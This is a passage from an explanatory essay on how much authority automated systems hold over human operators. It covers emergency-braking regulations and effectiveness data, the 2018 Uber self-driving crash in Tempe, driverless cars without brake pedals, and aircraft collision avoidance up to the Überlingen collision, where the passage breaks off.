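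The US standard is far less definite about overrides. Its requirements do not mention whether a driver can cancel braking that has already begun. The tests with a vehicle ahead do not settle the matter either, because the tester never tries to override the car. The tester releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning and keeps the wheel nearly straight. The preamble comes closest to addressing overrides when NHTSA notes that the rule does not specify what AEB must do when a driver steers to avoid a crash.

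The ban on off switches probably does not rule out an override through the pedals. NHTSA describes it as a ban on manual controls whose sole function is to deactivate AEB, and an accelerator has another function. A carmaker could therefore sell cars with the same accelerator override in Europe and America. Under these requirements alone, it could also sell an American version that keeps braking whatever the driver does.

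| | UN Regulation 152, as adopted in 2020 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Override while the car is braking | The driver must be able to interrupt it | No stated requirement |
| Off switch | Allowed, with conditions | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| Speeds at which AEB must work for a vehicle ahead | 10 to 60 km/h | Above 10 and below 145 km/h |
| Highest speed at which the car must stop short of a stationary car without the driver's help | About 40 km/h | 80 km/h |
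| Light in which pedestrian requirements apply | Daylight | Daylight and darkness |

So the UN regulation does not give the machine the "ultimate control" that people commonly claim it has, and nothing in the US requirements does either. The claim is closer to the truth in practice, because a car that brakes at 9 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in about 1.5 seconds. A driver surprised by the braking needs about that long to respond, so the car has already stopped by the time the driver presses the accelerator.

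At 100 km/h the stop takes about 3.1 seconds, and a surprised driver could cancel the second half of it. An override is therefore more useful on a motorway than in town. Needless braking is also more dangerous on a motorway, where the car behind may be travelling just as fast.

### How many crashes AEB prevents

The largest studies come from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data on driver assistance. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, the US Department of Transportation pays for the work, all partners have an equal vote, and decisions need consensus. The carmakers therefore help choose what PARTS studies, but MITRE, a non-profit company, holds and analyses the data.

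PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses equipment records from nine carmakers for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these records with police crash reports from 16 states and found 2.1 million vehicles in crashes relevant to the features studied.

Cars with AEB might crash less simply because their owners drive less or use quieter roads. To allow for this, the study compared how often cars in each group ran into the car ahead with how often they were hit from behind. AEB should prevent the first kind of crash and have little effect on the second, so the second measures exposure to traffic. If, for every 100 times they are hit from behind, cars without AEB run into the car ahead 100 times and cars with AEB do so 51 times, AEB has cut such crashes by 49%.

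The actual reduction in crashes was 49.1%, after adjusting for the driver, the road, the weather and the vehicle. It was 55.3% for crashes with at least a moderate injury and 41.8% for those with a serious or fatal injury. The last estimate is less precise (95% confidence interval 36.2% to 46.9%) because such crashes are rarer. The overall reduction rose from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for model years 2021–2023.

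Other estimates are close. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reported earlier PARTS results of up to 52% in newer models, though these used the same vehicle data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, estimated 50% in 2020.

These are very large effects for a safety device, but they do not isolate the effect of letting the machine brake on its own. Every car with AEB in the PARTS study also had a collision warning, so some crashes were presumably avoided because the driver heard the warning and braked. The study also recorded only whether a car left the factory with AEB, not whether the driver had since switched it off. If many drivers had, the effect of AEB when left on was larger than 49%.

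The method's more important limitation here is that it cannot measure how much harm false activations do. If AEB brakes a car for no reason and the car behind runs into it, the crash counts as a measure of exposure and not as harm from AEB, so more such crashes would make AEB look slightly better. If AEB caused cars to be hit from behind 5% more often, the true reduction in striking crashes would be about 47% instead of 49%. PARTS defends its choice of comparison crash by citing separate research that used the vehicles' mileage, and the error is unlikely to be large.

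### Pedestrians, darkness and speed

The evidence on pedestrians is much weaker. PARTS found that pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 8.5%. The estimate for serious and fatal injuries was 10.0%, but there were too few cases to be confident in it. IIHS had earlier estimated a reduction of 25 to 27% in pedestrian crashes. The PARTS figure also covers cyclists and people on scooters, whom some systems may detect less reliably, but that seems unlikely to explain the threefold difference.

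Darkness may explain why both figures are well below the one for rear-end crashes. NHTSA reports that 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, when cameras get the least light. About half of fatal rear-end crashes happen in daylight, and a car ahead has lights and a large metal body that reflects radar well. The US standard therefore includes pedestrian tests in near-total darkness, with headlights on low beam and again on high beam.

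High speed is difficult because the car must identify the obstacle sooner. Bosch, which makes AEB systems, told NHTSA that in its tests at about 75 km/h, the systems had trouble consistently combining data from several sensors in time to avoid the obstacle. NHTSA tested six cars from model year 2023 against the standard's requirements for avoiding a vehicle ahead. One car avoided contact at least once in every condition. In the hardest condition, where the vehicle ahead braked sharply from 80 km/h, that same car hit it in three of five runs, at about 5 km/h or less.

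Later models improved quickly. IIHS tested vehicles at 70 km/h with a stationary car ahead, and the share that avoided it in every run rose from 10% in model year 2023 to 56% in 2024. NHTSA (2024) cited these results when it answered objections to the standard. But the tests covered only one scenario, at a lower speed than the standard's most demanding tests.

### Braking without a reason

The harm from a false activation depends mostly on what is behind the car. If one false activation in 20 causes a crash from behind that is as bad as the crash AEB is meant to prevent, and lesser harms such as jolts are ignored, *F* is a twentieth of *L*. The break-even probability, *F* / (*F* + *L*), is then 4.8%, as in the earlier example. If the traffic is so dense that one false activation in four causes such a crash, the break-even probability rises to 20%.

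Suppose there is a pedestrian ahead, and hitting the pedestrian would be 20 times as bad as being hit from behind. If one false activation in 20 causes a crash, the break-even probability falls to about 0.25%. A car that braked at that threshold could brake unnecessarily 400 times, and cause 20 crashes from behind, for each pedestrian it saved. Few people would buy such a car, even though the harm it prevented would equal the harm it caused.

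A car also encounters far more harmless situations than emergencies. Suppose that in ten years it has one real emergency and passes a million parked cars, signs and bridges that might confuse its sensors. If it brakes needlessly for one in 100,000 of them, it will make ten false activations. With *F* at a twentieth of *L*, those ten together do half as much harm as the crash would. That cancels the benefit of the system if late braking averts only half the loss.

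These numbers are invented because nobody has good real ones. NHTSA acknowledged that it had too little data to quantify how often false activations happen or what their consequences are. It assumed that the new standard would not change the rate, and argued that since the estimated benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs, some extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to outweigh the benefits. That argument is reasonable up to a point, but cars that must stop from higher speeds have to brake on earlier and less certain predictions, so the rate is unlikely to stay the same without better sensors or software.

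The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, simulated a test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. It found that the car must respond within 0.35 seconds, faster than a driver following behind could react. Toyota added that no system can predict what the driver in front intends to do. Volkswagen pointed out that a pedestrian may change course, causing the car to brake unnecessarily. NHTSA called these claims largely speculative because none of the companies had supplied data showing that false activations would increase. Carmakers are best placed to collect such data, so its absence weakens their case.

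Toyota and Volkswagen also asked NHTSA to let cars touch the target at up to 10 km/h in the tests, partly to reduce false activations. This would probably do very little to reduce them. A car braking at 9 m/s² slows from 10 km/h to a stop in about 0.4 metres, so at 80 km/h a car allowed to make contact could start braking just 0.02 seconds later. The high test speeds do far more to force early braking than the ban on contact. For pedestrians, NHTSA estimated that allowing contact at these speeds would cause one additional death and 2,192 additional minor injuries a year.

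FMVSS 127 includes two false activation tests to guard against needless braking. One uses a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches, which radar can mistake for an obstacle. The car fails if it adds more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of braking to the driver's own. NHTSA concedes that two tests cannot cover every situation that triggers needless braking, and relies on its power to investigate defects for the rest. It has opened several investigations into AEB that brakes without cause, and carmakers have recalled vehicles because such braking might cause rear-end collisions.

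The Alliance thought it unfair to set a standard that pushes carmakers towards sensitive systems and then order recalls when those systems are too sensitive. It compared false activations with the injuries from early airbags, which regulators dealt with by changing the standard. NHTSA replied that those airbags injured people because the standard at the time required them to inflate so forcefully, whereas no standard requires a car to brake unnecessarily. The agency has the better argument, but recalls come only after drivers on public roads have discovered the fault.

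A driver with a faulty system can turn it off in a country that allows a switch. Under the United Nations regulation, false braking should not be so frequent that it encourages drivers to turn the system off, and designers should avoid braking where the driver would not recognise an impending collision. This second condition is stricter than the break-even probability, since it excludes some braking that would do good on average. US car dealers told NHTSA of a Consumer Reports survey in which only 59% of respondents were satisfied with their AEB. Under FMVSS 127, dissatisfied drivers will have to complain to the manufacturer or the regulator instead of turning the system off.

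There is still a good case for not letting drivers turn off AEB, because a driver who does so to avoid being jolted also removes protection from pedestrians and people in the car ahead, who have no say in that decision.

### The US rules at the end of 2026

AEB became common in the United States before any law required it. In 2016, 20 carmakers voluntarily committed to fitting it to at least 95% of their lighter vehicles, and later to include vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). IIHS announced in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), published on 2 December, that the carmakers had met the commitment, Stellantis last.

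A system could meet the commitment by slowing the car by 10 mph (16 km/h) in just one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h), or by 5 mph in both. NHTSA judged this inadequate because the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur in crashes above 25 mph. Congress had told the agency in 2021 to make AEB compulsory, and in May 2024 the agency issued FMVSS 127, which most carmakers must meet by September 2029. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year.

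Later in 2024 the agency clarified some details but refused to relax the speeds, allow contact or permit a general off switch. The industry then challenged the standard in court. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, April 2026) reported that the litigation, further regulatory action and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect.

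On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers and companies that modify vehicles. The change is still a proposal, open for comment for 60 days after its official publication, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes it sound settled. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change.

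The agency's reason is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, model year 2025 vehicles still had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false activations, the dangers of unexpected braking, and whether carmakers can meet the standard at all. Two years earlier, it had dismissed the industry's warnings about false activations for lack of data. By asking for that data now, NHTSA has reopened the question without conceding that the industry was right.

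Safety groups object to the delay. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called it unnecessary and dangerous. Chase (2026), in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, argued that an industry that already puts some form of AEB in 90% of new cars should be able to comply by 2029, and that NHTSA should not weaken the standard's provisions.

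The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of those systems only had to meet the undemanding terms of the voluntary commitment. The original deadline is better supported by the performance of a model year 2023 car that nearly met the standard for braking for a vehicle ahead. NHTSA noted that the car cost less than the average new car, and its makers had not designed it to comply. But one car's performance on a test track does not show how often the same system would brake unnecessarily over years on public roads.

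Chase also found the delay "particularly confounding" because the Department of Transportation is trying to speed up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which use automatic braking too. These vehicles may have no driver to brake when the system misses something or to accelerate when it brakes for no reason.

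## Self-driving cars: the Uber crash of 2018 and cars without a brake pedal

Before companies let cars drive with nobody at the wheel, they tested them with an employee in the driver's seat to step in when the software failed. The software and the employee both failed on the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

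The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB investigates US transport accidents but does not assign legal liability. Its investigators had the car's sensor records and video of both the road and the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez.

### The last six seconds

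The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 71 km/h in the right-hand lane. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the left, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | What the car and driver did |
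|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | None | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path | Car continued |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Car continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Car continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Car continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or along the next lane | Car continued |
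| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Car continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Car continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Car planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late to steer around; one-second delay began |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ended; alert sounded; car planned to slow gradually |
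| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez took the wheel, which ended automated driving |

The car slowed slightly before the impact, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. It hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software kept failing to predict Herzberg's path because it discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed its classification of her. It predicted where an object would go from its past positions and from a typical goal for that kind of object. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along the lane. Just after a change of classification, the software had no past positions from which to work out Herzberg's speed, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along her lane like a car or a bicycle.

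The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might want to cross. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking the person steadily, but it kept reclassifying her, which prevented steady tracking. Uber's backup drivers were trained to handle jaywalkers and encountered them routinely.

### Why the car did not brake hard

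Uber's engineers defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a crash would require braking at more than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. The delay also gave the driver a chance to take over. Uber told investigators it added the delay because it worried about false activations, which could make the car swerve or brake violently.

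After the delay, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed if this would still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. In terms of the break-even probability, the engineers counted the benefit of braking as zero unless it prevented the crash. This is a strange way to value braking, because a pedestrian is much more likely to survive being hit at a lower speed.

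Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when it detected the emergency. It had to brake at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in that distance, and police tests showed that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. Full braking at that moment could have stopped the car just in time. If the brakes took 0.3 seconds to reach full force, it could still have reduced the impact speed to less than 20 km/h.

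Removing the delay alone would have helped much less. Because of the limit on how quickly braking could increase, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of even 7 m/s², and it had only 1.2 seconds left. If it had started braking at once and kept to that limit, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 56 km/h.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the car brake to make a collision less severe, and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. It told the NTSB that these changes had not increased false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), and a car at that speed can wait longer before it has to brake.

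### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo had left the factory with its own automatic emergency braking and collision warning. Both worked when a person was driving but turned off whenever Uber's system took over. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons for this. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

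Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

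The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had a stake in the result. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph (69 km/h), the highest speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy. That car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

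In the simulation, Volvo's system began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The main difference was that Volvo's older, simpler system would then brake hard even if it could not prevent the crash, and Uber's would not. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's system on. Its engineers had resolved the conflict between the two systems by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and working with Volvo on rules for which braking command took priority.

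### A gap between two sets of duties

Uber explicitly divided the responsibilities between the software and the driver, as Smith's framework calls for. The software drove. The driver had to watch the road and the software, keep both hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The driver also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

In the worst emergencies, this division left hard braking to the driver. Yet the car did not alert the driver when it detected the emergency and began its delay. The alert came a second later, 0.2 seconds before the impact, which was too late to help. At level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a machine announces what it is about to do and does it unless the person objects. Uber's car gave no warning while it waited for the driver to act, and it did not brake hard when the driver failed to do so.

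The driver had final authority, because braking, steering or accelerating would have ended automated driving at once. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

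Uber had reason to expect inattention. People are poor at watching for rare failures, as Fitts warned in 1951, and the NTSB noted that they get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car, which let it run more cars but left one person to do both jobs.

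Uber's cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. They usually did so after someone had reported a problem, and in less than a year they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against their inattention. It also listed Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors.

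Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest (Jones Day, 2019). In a one-page letter, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. By then Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, Fortune (2019) reported.

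Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on a second phone. They argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone.

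Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, used the crash to illustrate the "moral crumple zone", her term for an operator who takes the blame for a failure they could barely control. In her view, blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology. She noted that news coverage soon focused on Vasquez, and that Tempe's police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. She also questioned whether it was reasonable to give anyone the job of backup driver, since people are bad at taking over from automation at the last moment.

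Elish thinks some automated systems have no moral crumple zone. Her example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display wrongly showed that it had not delivered a dose, so technicians could not have known about the fault. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had spent months looking into them and traced the fault to the manufacturer.

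There is a good case against applying the term to Vasquez. She had working controls, a clear view and enough time to act, and she had learnt in training that phones were forbidden. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge. Elish wrote before the NTSB finished its report, when it was still possible that Vasquez had been looking at the car's own screen as part of her work. The term would be a much better fit for a driver who had been watching the road and still had only 1.2 seconds to act.

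But a person can deserve blame and still take some that belongs to others. Vasquez did not design the delay, switch off Volvo's braking or decide that one employee was enough. Prosecutors charged her for her part in the death but charged nobody else at Uber for theirs. Polk gave no reasons, so it is hard to judge whether that reflected a real difference in guilt or just the difficulty of prosecuting a company for many small decisions.

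Experiments suggest that the public may divide blame in a similar way. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in cars that a human and a machine drove jointly. People gave machines substantial blame, often as much as humans in similar roles. In the 2020 version, however, the researchers reported that people blamed the machine less when both had made mistakes, as both had in Tempe. Beckers and colleagues (2022) found that people mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car even when they recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid the crash.

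### How long it takes to take over

Experiments suggest that even if Uber's car had sounded its alert as soon as it recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it would have been too late for most drivers. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulator that drove itself at 70 mph (113 km/h) and asked them at various points to take back control. When they had been watching the road, they took between 2.0 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of 4.6. When they had been reading, the median was 6.1 seconds.

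These drivers were in no danger, so they had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent. They also took over faster with an audible or vibrating alert than with a purely visual alert or none, and more slowly when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. A backup driver who is looking at a phone and hears no alert is therefore likely to take over slowly, even in an emergency.

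Drivers also vary in how long they need to take over, so if an engineer allows 5 seconds because the median driver needs 4.6, a large minority will be too late. The slowest drivers in the simulator needed more than 20 seconds, and at 71 km/h a car travels about 400 metres in that time. No sensor on Uber's car could detect a pedestrian that far away. A request to take over can work when the need for it can be predicted well in advance, as when the car is about to leave its mapped area, but not when someone steps into the road.

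Even after taking over the controls, a driver may not know whether to brake or swerve, or what is in the next lane.

Elish recounts that Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, concluded that it could not reasonably solve this "handoff problem" and changed its focus. If a person can't reliably take over at short notice, a company can automate less, so that the driver stays busy, or, as Waymo chose to do, build a car that never needs a driver.

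### Cars without a brake pedal

Most driverless taxis now in service still have pedals. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to let carmakers leave out the brake pedal if only an automated system can drive the vehicle. *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* describes the change as the agency's fifth update of safety standards for automated vehicles.

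The brake standard, FMVSS 135, requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Under the proposal, cars that a person can also drive would keep all their manual controls, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*. Axios' *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026) reported that cars without pedals would still have to stop within the same distances, and that steering wheels would still be required for now.

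Dropping the brake pedal requirement would mainly benefit companies that design vehicles for passengers only. *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (Popa, 2026) names Tesla's Cybercab and Amazon's Zoox. General Motors abandoned a similar vehicle, the Origin, in 2024, partly because it was unsure whether regulators would accept a vehicle without those controls, according to the trade newspaper TTNews.

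The government published the proposal on 26 June 2026 with comments due by 27 July, and NHTSA later extended the deadline by 30 days. The law firm Sidley notes in *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the pedal requirement stays in force until a final rule takes effect, although companies can apply for exemptions.

Removing the brake pedal makes little difference to a passenger in the back of a driverless taxi, because taxi passengers have never had one. It matters more to someone in the front seat, who could no longer use it to stop the car. A designer could still provide a button to make the car pull over, but the car's software would determine where and how it stopped.

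Removing the pedal also makes it more important to know how well the software drives. The brake standard measures how far the car travels once it starts braking, but in Tempe the problem was that the software did not brake. Sidley pointed out that NHTSA had yet to propose performance standards for automated driving systems. Along with the brake proposal, the agency withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary programme for companies that make or operate automated vehicles. In 2019 the NTSB had asked NHTSA to go further and require a safety assessment from every company testing automated cars on public roads, which NHTSA would then evaluate.

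### Who answers when there is no driver

When a car has no driver, responsibility for a crash moves to companies. In the United States, liability for crashes is mostly a matter of state law. An injured person can generally sue the company that runs the fleet for negligence, or the manufacturer for selling a defective product. Traffic law was written for cars with a driver to fine, but it has begun to change. A California law passed in 2024 allows police, from July 2026, to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

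Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to work out whether a sensor, a software update or a badly maintained brake caused the crash.

These arrangements match responsibility to control better than the one in Tempe did, but they do not eliminate the moral crumple zone, because drivers of other cars can still be blamed for crashes that are not entirely their fault. Elish noticed that human drivers often ran into the back of Google's test cars. The humans were officially at fault, but the cars may have been driving in ways that people did not expect. Uber's test cars were also often hit from behind. This happened in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents they had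 while driving themselves in the 18 months before the Tempe crash.

### What the crash data show

Most of the evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. By the end of 2025 its cars had driven 170.7 million miles (275 million km) with no one at the wheel, and they passed 200 million miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

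Studies of the crashes cover only part of that distance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. Over the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The later study covered 56.7 million miles and found that the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at junctions, where human drivers often misjudge a gap or fail to give way.

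Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo also had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Compared only with people driving recent cars that had modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This second comparison suggests that letting the machine drive all the time prevents many crashes that assistance such as automatic emergency braking does not.

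Waymo researchers took part in these studies, and its taxis work in a few cities that it has mapped carefully. The insurance figures include only claims against Waymo. If one of its cars brakes for no reason and another car hits it from behind, the claim will usually go to the other driver's insurer. Still, these biases alone are unlikely to explain differences this large.

The data provide much less evidence about deaths, which are rare even among human drivers. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven, so 200 million miles of average human driving would produce only two or three deaths. A fleet could be twice as safe as human drivers, or somewhat more dangerous, and have nearly the same number of deaths.

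Tesla and Zoox can't rely on Waymo's record to show that their own cars are safe either. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Its software had misclassified the collision. A person in the driver's seat would probably have realised that someone might be under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks.

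### Beyond an emergency exception

AEB takes control for a second or two, in one kind of danger, after the driver fails to act. The driver decides everything else. A driverless car also decides how fast to pass a school, whether to overtake a cyclist and when to pull out at a junction. People have plenty of time to make many of these decisions, so the argument that people are too slow cannot justify giving all of them to the machine.

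The justification for a driverless car has to be that it drives better than people overall, which takes much more evidence than justifying automatic emergency braking (AEB). A manufacturer can defend AEB by showing that it does more good than harm in a few well-defined situations. The evidence for a driverless car has to cover everything a driver does, including strange cases that happen once in millions of miles. Waymo's injury record provides much of that evidence for the cities where it operates.

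The Tempe crash is another reason to remove the driver. Uber kept a backup driver with final authority in the car, but gave that person a job that people do badly. Arizona's rules still treated the backup driver as a safeguard. From March 2018, a company testing a car with nobody inside had to give the state a written statement that, among other things, the car could bring itself to a reasonably safe stop if its driving system failed. A company that used a backup driver did not have to submit this statement.

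People still have authority over driverless cars, but they exercise it over whole fleets instead of single journeys. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death. Officials can use that power to keep a dangerous system off the road, but not to intervene when a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

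## Collision avoidance in aircraft

If an air traffic controller's instructions conflict with those of the cockpit's collision avoidance system in the last seconds before a possible collision, pilots must now follow the system. This is the rule even though the controller, unlike the officials who oversee driverless cars, can intervene up to the moment of collision by speaking to the pilots.

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which issues commands to climb or descend that pilots usually carry out themselves. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 and F-35 fighters takes over the controls and pulls the aircraft away from the ground, but the pilot can override it.

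### How two aircraft agree on a manoeuvre

TCAS came into service only after several mid-air collisions. According to Eurocontrol's *ACAS Guide* (2025), the airline industry began work on a collision avoidance system in 1955, and a collision over the Grand Canyon the next year led airlines and authorities to push it forward. Later prototypes worked in staged tests but would have given too many needless alarms in busy airspace. The US Congress made such a system compulsory after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, now counts at least 25,000 aircraft with TCAS.

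TCAS needs no equipment on the ground. It sends out radio signals, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply automatically with their altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the change in distance gives the closing speed. TCAS then estimates how long the pilots have:

time to closest approach = distance / closing speed

In 1956, John Morrel, an American scientist, proposed that collision avoidance systems should use time instead of distance, because an alarm set to a fixed distance would sound too late for fast aircraft or too early for slow ones. Two aircraft closing at 710 knots have 36 seconds before they meet when they are 7.11 nautical miles (13.2 km) apart. At a closing speed of 200 knots, they have 36 seconds when they are 2 nautical miles apart.

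The formula can overestimate the time left when aircraft converge slowly. Two aircraft half a mile apart and closing at 10 knots have three minutes by this estimate, but a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also reacts to aircraft that come within a short fixed distance.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the timing of TCAS alarms. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS first announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the closest approach. Pilots should then look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet. At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft will also pass too close vertically, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory". A synthetic voice calls "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", and the vertical speed display marks safe rates in green and dangerous ones in red.

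TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent by comparing the gap each would produce, and where possible it avoids making the aircraft cross each other's altitude. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems must not send both aircraft in the same direction. The first system to choose a direction transmits its choice over a data link, and the other takes the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses its choice.

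The manoeuvre is gentle. TCAS is designed for a pilot who responds within 5 seconds and accelerates up or down at about a quarter of gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. In 36 seconds, an aircraft in level flight can move about 740 feet up or down. If both crews respond, the aircraft pass nearly 1,500 feet (450 metres) apart.

### The collision near Überlingen

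On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying north and a Tupolev 154 flying west were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. The Boeing carried two pilots and the Tupolev 69 people. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft.

The controller was alone because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice the company had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual warning of conflicts on the radar screen. The controller was also guiding a delayed Airbus to another airport, which meant moving between two workstations and using two radio frequencies. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich but could not get through.

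| Seconds before collision | Controller | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Had not yet intervened | TCAS announced "traffic, traffic" | TCAS announced "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Began telling the Tupolev to descend | Flew level | Flew level |
| 36 | Finished the instruction | TCAS announced "descend"; the captain complied | TCAS announced "climb" as the pilot began to descend |
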